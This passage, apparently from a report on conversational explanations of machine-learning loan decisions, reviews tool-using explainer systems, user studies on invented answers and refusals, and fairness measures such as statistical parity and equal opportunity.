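The reply leaves out many other limits of the table that do not bear on her question. It does not mention that the figures apply only to her, or that they do not show what the model learned from past borrowers or what causes people to miss payments.

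Even the sentence about comparisons may be more than she needs. Lithander and colleagues found that the words "This statement is false" corrected beliefs about the brain as effectively as a refutation with reasons. A lender could test a shorter version. The reason might still be worth keeping, because it would also help her if she next asked about spending more years in her job.

A developer could add, labeled as general knowledge, that lenders often prefer higher incomes. In this case, that might undo the correction by giving her a new reason to read the −0.12 as a promise. If the narrator includes the statement at all, it should repeat that this lender's model may behave differently.

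The wording also has to fit the predictive model. The first sentence of the reply would be false if the narrator had what it needs for the linear calculation described earlier. So the knowledge base needs an entry for SHAP values as used with this lender's model, and someone has to revise it when the lender changes the model.

This reply corresponds to the restricted chatbot in the experiment, which performed worse than the full system. If the lender lets the narrator run the predictive model, the narrator can replace the last three sentences with the applicant's new score once she says whether her repayments would stay the same.

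## Running further tools to get the answer

The lender's software can check what would happen if the applicant earned 10,000 more. It only has to change her income, run the predictive model again and read the new score. A narrator that can start this run can answer her question instead of guessing or sending her to the loans team.

This is the strongest case for tools. Unlike the attribution, a new run gives a definite answer to her question, because the score comes from this lender's model. The method works for any type of model, and an employee can check the answer by entering the same figures. It also takes little compute, since her question needs only one or two runs, far fewer than a SHAP table.

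### The income question, step by step

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, present a system that translates each question into a command and then runs it. In their notation, the applicant's question becomes something like this:

`likelihood(change(filter(applications, id, 217), income, 10000, increase))`

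The system works through the command from the inside out. "Filter" finds her application, number 217 in this example. "Change" adds 10,000 to her income. "Likelihood" runs the predictive model on the altered application and returns the probability, which is her new score. The system then puts this score into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

The command follows her wording but may not capture what she meant, because it leaves her debt ratio at 45%, as if her repayments would rise with her income. If her repayments would stay the same, the command also has to lower the ratio to about 34%. The notation allows several changes at once, but somebody has to know that income and debt ratio are connected. The lender's developers could write a rule that recalculates the ratio whenever the income changes, or have the narrator ask her about her repayments first.

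Suppose the model gives these scores:

| Version of her application | Income | Debt ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 30,000 | 45% | 0.32 | Refused |
| Higher income, same debt ratio | 40,000 | 45% | 0.40 | Refused |
| Higher income, same repayments | 40,000 | 34% | 0.53 | Approved |

Both new scores are correct outputs of the model, yet they lead to opposite answers. Once she has said that her repayments would stay the same, the narrator could reply:

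> I ran the lender's model again with your income at 40,000. Your repayments stayed at 13,500 a year, so your debt ratio fell from 45% to 34%. Your score would be 0.53, which is above the 0.50 needed for approval. This assumes that nothing else in your application changes.

The second sentence lets her check that the software ran the right case. The last sentence matters because a real raise often comes with other changes, such as a new job that resets her years of employment.

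The reply also covers only one person and one amount. It does not show whether a raise of 5,000 would be enough, or whether another applicant with the same income would gain as much. And it does not explain why the model scores her higher.

### Fixed commands

Slack and colleagues' system, TalkToModel, has about two dozen operations. Besides those in the example, they include finding counterfactuals, listing the most important features and summarizing the model's errors. A small language model translates the question into a command, and the software limits the language model at every step to words that keep the command valid. Ordinary programs then run the command and fill in a fixed reply, so the language model never writes about the results. Slack and colleagues chose fixed replies to keep out invented content.

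TalkToModel's weak point is translating questions into commands. With the best language model tested, the command exactly matched the right one for 63.5% of questions about German credit data and 76.8% of those about diabetes. The match rate was 44.6% for credit questions that combined operations in ways the training examples had not. A wrong translation can produce a true answer to a different question. In one conversation, a user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and reported that the patient was likely to have diabetes. The user could spot the mistake only because the reply listed the values.

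Because the system can only produce valid commands, it also has to turn every question into some operation, even when none fits. Slack and colleagues report that their commands cover 30 of the 31 Question Bank questions they considered, after excluding those about the social setting, but this means only that a command exists for each of the 30. For "why" questions, the command returns the importance of the features. If the applicant asked why her debt ratio counts against her, she would learn that it is important to her score, which she already knows.

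TalkToModel does at least test its attributions before showing one. It computes SHAP values and four versions of LIME, then adds random noise to the features that each ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

(1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here x is the person's record, f(x) is the model's prediction, εₙ is the noise in the nth of N = 10,000 copies, and m is a row of ones and zeros that limits the noise to the chosen features. The system repeats this for the top feature, the top two and so on up to half the features, then keeps the attribution with the highest total. This favors attributions that find the features the model responds to. But the noise is small, so a good result would not show how the model responds to a raise of 10,000.

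In one study, 45 healthcare workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning, tried to answer five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts. With TalkToModel, they answered 86.2% of the questions, and 91.8% of those answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7%, and 66.1% of those answers were right. The difference was similar for thirteen people with graduate-level training. Some of the questions were "what if" questions like the applicant's, and both systems could answer every question. The study therefore shows that tools help people get answers that exist, but it did not test what happens when no answer exists. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to question could create a false sense of trust.

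### Letting a language model choose the tools

In newer systems, a general language model replaces the specially trained translator. The developer describes each available function to the model, which picks one and fills in the details. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) tested this on two overlapping sets of 100 questions about a model of energy consumption. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose exactly the right functions and details for 93% to 94% of the questions, and GPT-5 mini did so for 74% to 79%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of Slack and colleagues, who used different questions, but the best result suggests that translation is no longer the main obstacle.

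*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes the medical version of this system, which separates the language model from the results more strictly than TalkToModel does. The language model picks from twenty functions and writes a sentence about what it is going to do. The software then runs the functions and displays their output in fixed templates. The language model never receives the output, either in that turn or later. The main purpose is to keep patients' data away from outside companies, but the design also prevents the language model from misquoting a result.

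The drawback is that the narrator cannot discuss the results. If the applicant saw her score of 0.53 and asked whether it was comfortably above the threshold, the narrator could not answer, because it would not have the score. Five people with healthcare backgrounds compared the system with a dashboard and found strengths in both. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three wanted a tool that combined the two.

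*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The system can use several tools in a row, some of which it generates from the predictive model's own code. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, set to different levels of randomness, each propose a plan, and a further call merges them. The user can edit the plan before it runs. If the plan includes a new prediction, the user also sees the predictive model's input values and can correct them. The applicant could then notice that her debt ratio was still 45%.

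A good plan does not guarantee a good answer. When the researchers asked what user data a movie recommender relied on, a suitable plan led to a correct answer in one run and a failure in another. They suggest letting the system try again until the answer is satisfactory. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues object in *SIMXAI* (2026) that almost any plausible answer is likely to satisfy the user. The objection is strong for someone like the applicant, who has nothing to compare an answer with.

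### SimXAI and its eleven functions

Nguyen and colleagues' own system, SimXAI, is simpler. A single language model with 8 billion parameters reads the question and the conversation so far, chooses a function, fills in its details and writes the reply from the output. The eleven functions follow the Question Bank. One returns a prediction, four explain a single prediction or what would change or preserve it, and one handles "what if" questions. The other five cover the explained model's overall behavior, accuracy, data, output and general description.

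SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of 462 separate questions and for 88% of 26 questions in short conversations. In two sets of longer conversations written by GPT-5.1, it was right for 92.5% of 40 questions and 96% of 31. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the replies to these 71 questions with the function's output. The output fully supported 93.6% of the replies in one set and 91.5% in the other, so the language model added or changed something in roughly one reply out of 13, even though it had the result. They stress that this comparison measures whether the replies agree with the tool, not whether the tool is right about the predictive model.

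They then gave 30 members of the public two versions of TalkToModel, the original and one in which SimXAI handled the conversation. Both versions used the same predictive model and explanation methods.

| Measure | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
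| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Preferred by | 16.7% | 80.0% |

The large improvement must come from the conversation, since nothing else changed. But the researchers chose questions that the tools could answer, so this study did not test out-of-scope questions either.

SimXAI asks the user for clarification when a function lacks a required detail. A "what if" function needs only a person, a feature and an amount, and the applicant's question supplies all three, so nothing in the published procedure would prompt the system to ask about her repayments. It could run the model with her debt ratio still at 45% and correctly report a score of 0.40, and she would conclude that the raise was no use.

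### When no function fits

In SimXAI's procedure, the language model first determines whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from what the researchers call internal knowledge, meaning its training and the conversation so far. The procedure then ends without checking the answer or labeling its source.

Answering without a function is reasonable for a greeting or a question about what "average" means. But the language model may also do this with a question about the predictive model if no function matches it. None of the eleven functions explains why a high debt ratio should matter. The language model might choose the function for explaining a prediction, which would return the −0.20 again, or it might skip the functions and write about households with little money to spare. There is also no function for fairness. The general description of the predictive model includes its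 limitations, but that helps only if a developer has written something about how the model treats women. No function covers who is responsible for the model or what the lender intends by using it.

Such an answer may be more misleading here than in a system without tools, because the applicant has just received several figures from the lender's model and the next reply appears in the same chat and style. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often SimXAI takes this path or how often it then makes something up.

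ECHO's planner can also answer directly, and one of its "tools", Knowledge Retrieval, consists of prompting a language model for information. A plan that lists this tool looks like research, even though that step doesn't use the predictive model.

| System | What it can run | Who words the results | Where general knowledge can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | About two dozen operations | Templates | Almost nowhere |
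| Explainability Assistant (medical version) | 20 functions | Templates | The sentence written before the results |
| ECHO | Built-in tools and others made from the model's code | Language model | Direct answers, Knowledge Retrieval, final wording |
| SimXAI | 11 functions | Language model | Answers without a function, final wording |

A developer could limit unaided answers to definitions and small talk. The system would then give a scope disclosure for any other question without a matching function. Xuan and colleagues also let a language model choose among predefined operations, but their system first checks the question against written limits.

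### The right tool and the wrong answer

A narrator can also invent an answer after calling a suitable tool. Vanbrabant and colleagues show this with a decision tree that predicts heart disease and classes a fictional patient, Bob, as at risk. They asked ECHO how Bob could improve his prediction. ECHO retrieved the full structure of the tree, looked at the data and advised him to lower his cholesterol, improve his blood pressure and exercise more. This is ordinary medical advice, but according to the researchers, the tree does not include cholesterol.

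The researchers had set up the case so that a slightly higher blood pressure would change the prediction. When they asked what would happen if it rose to 110, ECHO ran the model, which now classed Bob as not at risk, with 93% certainty. ECHO had already retrieved the tree containing this information, but the answer emerged only when it tested the change directly. In an earlier reply, ECHO had attributed Bob's risk mainly to his age and high cholesterol. If the tree does ignore cholesterol, that reply was wrong too, although the researchers present it as a success.

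### Testing each claim on the model

Kim and colleagues try to catch such claims before the user sees them. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), treats the narrator's first draft as a set of guesses about the predictive model. A language model plans which tools to use, runs them and writes the draft. It then checks the draft in four steps:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims, each specific enough to test.
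2. It notes the evidence for each claim. A claim that rests only on SHAP values or on the language model's general knowledge needs a test, as does one that conflicts with the facts of the case.
3. It plans up to three tests for each of these claims, choosing ones that the claim could fail.
4. It runs the tests on the predictive model and gives each claim a verdict.

The verdict on a claim is "refuted" if the model's behavior contradicts it, "corroborated" if the behavior fits it, and "inconclusive" if the test failed or could be read either way. The language model then writes the final answer. It should drop or rewrite refuted claims, and leave out inconclusive ones or mark them as uncertain.

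Only two tools count for the tests. One edits the input and runs the model. The other searches for a counterfactual and accepts it only if running the model confirms that the decision changes. Kim and colleagues call these tools inherently faithful because running the model shows whether their output is true. SHAP values don't count because they can suggest a claim but cannot confirm it.

Suppose the applicant's narrator drafts the sentence "Your debt ratio counted heavily because your income is low." FAX could lower her debt ratio by the same amount at her present income and at a higher one, then compare how much her score rises. If it rises as much or more at the higher income, the claim is false. But if the narrator added that the model penalizes debt because heavily indebted people miss payments, no change to her application could contradict it. The verdict could only be "inconclusive",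 and the narrator should leave the reason out or mark it as uncertain. FAX can help check claims about what the model does, but not claims about its training data or the world.

Even a corroborated claim has only survived a few tests on one case. Kim and colleagues warn against reading "verified" as a guarantee.

### The 41 scenarios

To test FAX, Kim and colleagues needed models whose behavior a language model could not guess from general knowledge, so they trained three players for Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft. One earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for collecting items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 test scenarios combines a player, a moment in the game and a question. Ten of the questions are about why the player does something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Eleven are "what if" questions,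 ten are about when the player would do something else, such as sleep, and ten are about its plans.

For each explanation, a second language model writes five predictions. Each consists of a change to the game and the action the player should then take if the explanation is right. A program makes the change and runs the player, and the explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true.

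| Version | Why | What if | When | Plan | Average | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, no language model | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX workflow without verification | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
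| FAX | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Access to tools made little difference by itself. It helped with "what if" questions, which a tool can answer directly, but not with "why" questions, where the narrator has to interpret the results. On the ten "why" questions, both unverified versions with tools scored lower than the dashboard's raw output. With so few questions, the exact gap means little, but the narrators clearly did not turn the tools' output into better explanations. Verification raised the score on "why" questions from 0.13 to 0.54.

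A language model also assigned the fluency scores, which hardly differ between the versions that use a language model. A reader could not tell from the writing which explanations had passed a test.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the language model could improve the same drafts without running any tests. They asked it to reflect on what to keep, revise or remove. The resulting explanations scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX, which tests the drafts on the model being explained, scored 0.40 in this second round of scoring and did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

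### What the score leaves open

A score of 0.46 means that another language model, reading the explanation, correctly predicted the player's action 46% of the time, not that 46% of the explanation's statements are true. A true but vague explanation can score badly because it gives the model little to predict from, which partly explains the dashboard's low score.

The predictions also depend on the explanation, so different versions are tested on different predictions. This may favor FAX, because if its answer includes the result that the player still makes a pickaxe without any iron, the second language model can propose that same change and correctly predict the outcome. Kim and colleagues give such copied predictions less weight in their later tests on medical, criminal justice and credit data, but they don't mention doing so for the game.

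FAX also runs the players more often than the other versions. The researchers did not test a version that could make as many extra runs without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the gain may come simply from having more information. When a smaller language model made the predictions, FAX's score fell to 0.28 but was still the highest. Both predicting models belong to the same family as the narrator, and no people took part. FAX processed about 2.6 times as much text per question as the workflow without verification.

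### Results on loan and medical data

The advantage disappeared on three familiar datasets about diabetes, repeat offending and German credit. The score here measures how often an explanation correctly predicts whether a change raises or lowers the model's output, so guessing would score about 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, its workflow without verification 0.71 and TalkToModel 0.65. A language model with no tools scored highest, at 0.74. On the credit data, which is closest to the applicant's case, that model scored 0.74 and FAX 0.63.

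The language model without tools had no access to the predictive models, so it must have been relying on general knowledge. It could answer that higher glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes, and this would be right for most models trained on such data. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. An answer based on general knowledge would still treat the missing feature as important, even though the new models could not use it.

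FAX then scored 0.71. The score without tools fell, but the paper reports it as 0.60 in the tables and 0.68 in the text, so the size of the drop is unclear. Most of the drop came from the data on repeat offending. The score rose on the diabetes data, and the two methods tied at 0.66 on the credit data. The comparison is slightly unfair because the prompt for the version without tools left out the dataset description.

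These results show that an ordinary loan model is a poor test of whether a narrator's explanations reflect the model or the narrator's own expectations. A lender would learn more by testing the narrator on a model that does something unusual, such as favoring applicants who have no checking account. Tools may still be necessary for ordinary loan models, because an applicant needs to know whether her score would reach 0.50, and a correct guess about the direction of a change doesn't tell her that.

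## Whether people notice an invented answer

Suppose the narrator tells the applicant that earning 10,000 more would raise her score to 0.55, but nothing in the explanation she received supports that figure. The answer misleads her if she takes it as a fact about the lender's model. If she treats it as a guess, it does her little harm, and a narrator that answers freely may still give her some useful background.

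Wu's case for refusing assumes that she would not notice an invented answer. In surveys by Martens and colleagues, people found even unsupported stories convincing. This does not settle the question, because someone can find a story convincing and still not act on it.

She could also become suspicious in two ways. She might doubt the figure because it seems too high, which takes some knowledge of lending. Or she might realize that her explanation could not have produced it, which takes some knowledge of SHAP values. An experiment can easily measure one kind of suspicion and miss the other.

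### Rating answers under a strict rule

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the applicant's situation. The researchers took 20 exchanges from recorded conversations in which people questioned a system about a credit or diabetes model and the system answered from templates. They then instructed a GPT-4 model to write a second answer to each question from the same explanation, without adding anything to it.

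Nine AI specialists and 11 laypeople then rated both answers from 1 to 5. Under the guidelines, they had to count anything absent from the context as incorrect, however plausible it was. This is the right rule for an out-of-scope question because it counts an invented reason as an error even if the reason happens to be true.

| Average rating | Specialists: template | Specialists: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
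|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |

Specialists rated the language model's answers as less correct than the templates' answers, while laypeople rated them as slightly more correct. The abstract presents both results as findings, but only the difference in the specialists' ratings is statistically significant.

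Specialists and laypeople gave the language model's answers almost the same score for correctness, 3.82 and 3.79, so the scores are not evidence that specialists notice inventions that laypeople miss. The two groups disagreed about the templates, which laypeople marked down by nearly a full point. Feustel and colleagues mention that some templates were technical and less polished, so laypeople may have mistaken awkward writing for inaccuracy.

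The raters also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha for correctness was 0.018 among specialists and 0.036 among laypeople, even though the researchers calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. Alpha for coherence was nearly 0.5 in both groups.

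The difference between the averages could be real even though agreement was low, because most specialists could rate the language model slightly lower while objecting to different answers. But testing whether people notice invented answers requires an agreed list of unsupported statements, which these ratings cannot provide. Also, only three specialists and four laypeople rated all 20 exchanges, partly because some SHAP charts failed to display.

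Specialists' correctness ratings fell most for answers about SHAP values, from 4.55 with templates to 2.35 with the language model. The system had flipped the axis of its charts to make them easier to read, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention and got the direction of an effect wrong. The clearest sign that anyone caught errors therefore concerns misreadings rather than invented answers. Laypeople also scored the language model's SHAP answers lower, though not significantly, and still preferred them to the templates.

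### Relying on an assistant that explains loan decisions

Ratings do not show what people would do with an answer. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied decisions instead, asking 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided on each applicant alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from a predictive model that was right 70% of the time.

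One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore explanations with the same five tools: SHAP values, a counterfactual, new predictions for changed inputs, a path through a decision tree, and a plot of each feature's average effect. One of these groups used a dashboard, another used a chatbot with buttons, and a third used a version of the chatbot that also commented on the person's own reasons. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose a tool and put the result into words.

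| Interface | Average time | Final decision matched the advice | Kept a correct decision when the advice was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 minutes | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 86% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 52 minutes | 89% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot that commented on reasons | 45 minutes | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model assistant | 62 minutes | 89% | 11% | 63% |

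People who had been right gave way to wrong advice far more often when they could explore explanations, and most often with the language model. With it, they kept their right answer only 11% of the time, significantly less than the 29% with the dashboard but not significantly less than with the other chatbots. When they had been wrong and the advice was right, they switched 48% of the time, not significantly more than the 35% in the group with advice alone. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

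The abstract also reports that the conversational interface gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but the main test found no significant difference in how well they felt they understood the system. The researchers also compared the SHAP ranking with the three features that people named as most important to their decisions. The group with the language model did significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups with explanations. The measure is imperfect, since someone could understand the model and still decide for other reasons. But this group followed the model's advice as often as any other, so disagreement with the model probably doesn't explain the low score.

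A lender that only asked customers how much they trusted the narrator would have missed the problem. Trust was slightly lower with the language model than with the first three interfaces, but the difference was not significant. People who had any of those three interfaces found the system more understandable and predictable than people who had only the advice.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works better than they do. If so, an applicant may be least likely to question an invented answer just after a long and fluent conversation. But the researchers did not test this directly, because the wrong information was the model's advice and they did not measure whether the assistant invented anything. They acknowledge that some participants may have wanted information that the five tools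 did not cover. They also added the language-model group after registering their plan, and each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice.

### Narratives about the wrong case

Someone who gains confidence just from seeing a fluent text is unlikely to notice what is wrong with it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether fluent text alone raises confidence by giving readers narratives about the wrong case. The readers were two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives, and no people took part.

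The predictive model estimated a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. The judges saw the prediction, the inputs, the SHAP values and the model's usual accuracy, and had to say how large the error was likely to be. Some also received a narrative about that week, and others received one about a different week.

| Narrative | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
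| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while confidence rose about as much with the wrong narrative as with the right one. The judges could have seen that the wrong narrative did not match the SHAP values in front of them. A reader who misses that mismatch would probably also miss an added reason that no number contradicts.

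However, the effect is small. The increase was significant for the right narrative but just missed significance for the wrong one (p = 0.051). An earlier experiment in the paper also compared judges with and without a narrative, who otherwise had the same information, and found no significant increase in confidence.

A third experiment tested "what if" questions. Lukassen and colleagues changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, for instance by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by a quarter. The judges had to predict whether the model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 53% of the time with the SHAP values and 58% with a narrative added, which is not a significant difference. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and always answering "higher" would be right 47% of the time, because the output rose in 28 of the 60 cases. By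 that standard, the judges learned little about the effect of a change from either the SHAP values or the narrative.

The most worrying result came from a test with faulty data. The researchers replaced the earlier weeks' consumption with figures that were too low for the cold season or too high for the warm one, reran the predictive model and SHAP, and asked the judges whether each prediction was reliable. The judges identified 30% of the unreliable predictions without a narrative, but only 15% with one. On ordinary weeks, they correctly accepted 95% of the predictions without a narrative and 98% with one, so the narratives mainly made them more likely to call a prediction reliable.

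These narratives described SHAP values that were correct for the faulty inputs. They misled the judges without inventing anything, by making the result sound sensible. A lender's narrator could mislead people in the same way if the software had recorded the wrong debt ratio for the applicant.

How far this applies to people is unknown. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be swayed even more, because readers tend to trust fluent writing. But an applicant knows her own income and debts and may spot a wrong figure at once. A stronger language model might also catch more errors than these two did.

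### Reactions to "I don't know"

People may prefer an answer they doubt to an honest refusal. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. An AI assistant gave as many false answers as correct ones. It refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and some groups also received a short reason for each refusal.

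People noticed some difference, rating the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. Yet they were more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, satisfaction with them averaged 1.23 out of 5 without a reason and 1.91 with one, such as a lack of relevant information. When the assistant refused four questions, giving a reason made no significant difference to satisfaction.

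This matters for a narrator that explains a single decision, because most questions people asked the chatbots in the study by Xuan and colleagues were out of scope. A narrator without tools might have to refuse far more than four questions in 18. However, the reasons that Nahar and colleagues tested were a few words long and corrected no misunderstandings, so the result may not hold for a full scope disclosure.

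Refusals did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the assistant, which should reassure a lender worried about losing customers' goodwill. However, people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the assistant that never refused, and they were worse than others at telling correct answers from false ones.

When an assistant sometimes refused to answer, people did not rate its other answers as more accurate. The researchers conclude that users do not automatically see caution as a sign of good judgment. But half of the assistant's answers were false in every group, so the assistants that refused were no more accurate when they did answer, and people were right not to trust them more. The experiment cannot show how people would treat a narrator whose refusals replaced false answers.

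These results apply to the applicant only by analogy. The participants could compare a false statement about health or geography with what they already knew, whereas she has never seen the lender's model respond to a raise. The researchers also asked for an accuracy rating after every answer, which probably made participants more critical than usual.

Nahar and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing an out-of-scope question. People questioned fictional characters that a language model had generated from survey data, and one question had no answer in those data. The characters made up an answer in 52% of cases, and people accepted it more than half the time. The participants were gathering information from the characters, much as the applicant does from her narrator. But only 54 people took part, and they had no explanation to check the answer against.

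A made-up answer may also keep people from recognizing that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose questions on which the language model's advice would usually be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

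In the first two experiments, people without access to advice declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for advice declined 6% and 3%. In a later experiment without payment for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when advice was available, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little. Even with a reminder of the payment before every question, people with access to advice declined only 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%.

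In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and again almost nobody declined to answer. An applicant who knows she cannot predict the effect of a raise may similarly stop feeling unsure once the narrator gives her a figure. She would have a better excuse than the participants, because a narrator on the lender's website appears to have access to the lender's model. But a question about her own finances matters more to her than film trivia, and she can look for the figure in her table.

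In another experiment that Nahar and colleagues summarize, people were less confident in a language model and less likely to rely on it when it used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) examined refusals on safety grounds and found that every way of refusing lowered people's opinion of an assistant, but that complying in part lowered it least. The assistant could have answered those requests, so the study is only a distant parallel. If the result carries over, an applicant would react better to a reply that includes what her explanation does show than to a bare refusal.

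### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies gave ordinary people an explanation, added a statement the explanation did not support, and measured both whether they noticed and what they did next. An experiment on a loan model could do this.

In most existing studies, the wrong answers were also false statements about the world or about a case, so people who knew the subject could catch them. To prevent this, researchers could use two loan models, like those in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, that have the same SHAP table for an applicant but respond in opposite ways to a raise. The narrator's claim that a raise would get her approved would then be true of one model and false of the other, so the only correct judgment would be that the table does not support the claim.

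Participants would play the applicant, see the table and ask about a raise. Chance would determine which reply they received:

| Reply about the raise | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None, only the table | How many people already believe that a raise would help |
| An invented score | How much the invention adds to that belief |
| General knowledge about lending, labeled as such | Whether the label prevents the added belief |
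| A scope disclosure | Whether the belief falls below its starting level |

The group that gets no reply is essential because an invented answer does extra harm only if it leads more people to believe that a raise would help, or makes people more confident that it would.

Each participant would then decide whether to give up part of their payment for a simulated raise. They would earn it back with a bonus only if the model approved the new application. This would show whether people act on a claim they doubt. The question about noticing unsupported statements should come after this decision, because asking people to look for them makes them more careful than a real applicant.

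For that question, participants would mark each statement in the reply as supported or unsupported by the table. The reply should include some statements that the table supports, such as that the debt ratio lowered the score by 0.20. If people marked 60% of the invented statements as unsupported but also 50% of the supported ones, they would mostly be expressing general distrust, and the difference of 10 percentage points would be a better measure of noticing than the 60% alone.

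Letting the narrator answer freely would be fairly harmless if people recognized most invented answers and if those who read one paid for the raise no more often than those who saw only the table. If they paid more often and marked invented and supported statements the same way, the invented answers would be misleading them. If they recognized the inventions but still paid more often, labeling an invented figure would not be enough, and the lender would have to keep it out of the reply.

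Some of the models should also behave unexpectedly, so that a narrator's sensible-sounding reason conflicts with the table. Researchers could then test whether people notice a contradiction more readily than missing evidence. Loan officers should take part as a separate group, because they know more about lending than applicants do and could learn over many cases which of the narrator's statements to check.

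## Whether any tool can say that a model is fair

The applicant also asked whether the model is fair to women. A new run of the model could answer her question about income, but running it again with her sex changed from female to male works only if sex is one of the model's inputs. If the lender left it out, her score stays at 0.32 regardless of how the model treats women in general.

### Why one explanation is not enough

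Her refusal and her table could be the same whether the model approves more women than men or half as many.

Generalizing from one explanation is risky even when no groups are being compared. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines a model that judges whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words with an even more positive meaning contributed at least as much. A rule for such words' values had to allow anything from −0.01 to 1 to be right 90% of the time.

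Leaving sex out of the model does not make it fair either. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) discusses fairness through unawareness, a definition under which a model is fair if it does not explicitly use a protected attribute such as sex or race. But other features, known as proxies, can carry the same information. If more women than men in the lender's records work part-time, a model that penalizes short working hours will tend to give women lower scores, even though sex is not one of its inputs.

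*FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool for software developers and reports a test on a model trained on census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received favorable predictions at 56% of the other group's rate. The tool trains the neural network it tests, so the result shows that proxies can produce such a gap, but not how any lender's model behaves.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, argue that one can still find proxy discrimination in a single decision. Their method combines a formal explanation of the decision with background knowledge about which features stand in for a protected attribute. It also matches people in different groups who have the same aptitude, which for a loan would be the ability to repay. They demonstrate it on examples from German credit data. However, much of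 the evidence comes from the background knowledge, which the applicant's table does not include, and somebody has to decide which people are equally able to repay.

### Two measures that disagree

Suppose the lender tests its model on 200 past applicants. The lender gave all of them loans under an earlier policy, so it knows who repaid. Their sex is not an input to the model, but the lender has recorded it separately.

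| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Repaid their loan | 40 | 70 |
| Approved by the model | 30 | 60 |
| Approved and repaid | 28 | 49 |
| Approved but did not repay | 2 | 11 |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves someone, and A is the person's group, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

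The model approves 30% of women and 60% of men, so it clearly fails.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who repay, written as Y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

The model approves 28 of the 40 women who repaid and 49 of the 70 men. Both are 70%, so it passes.

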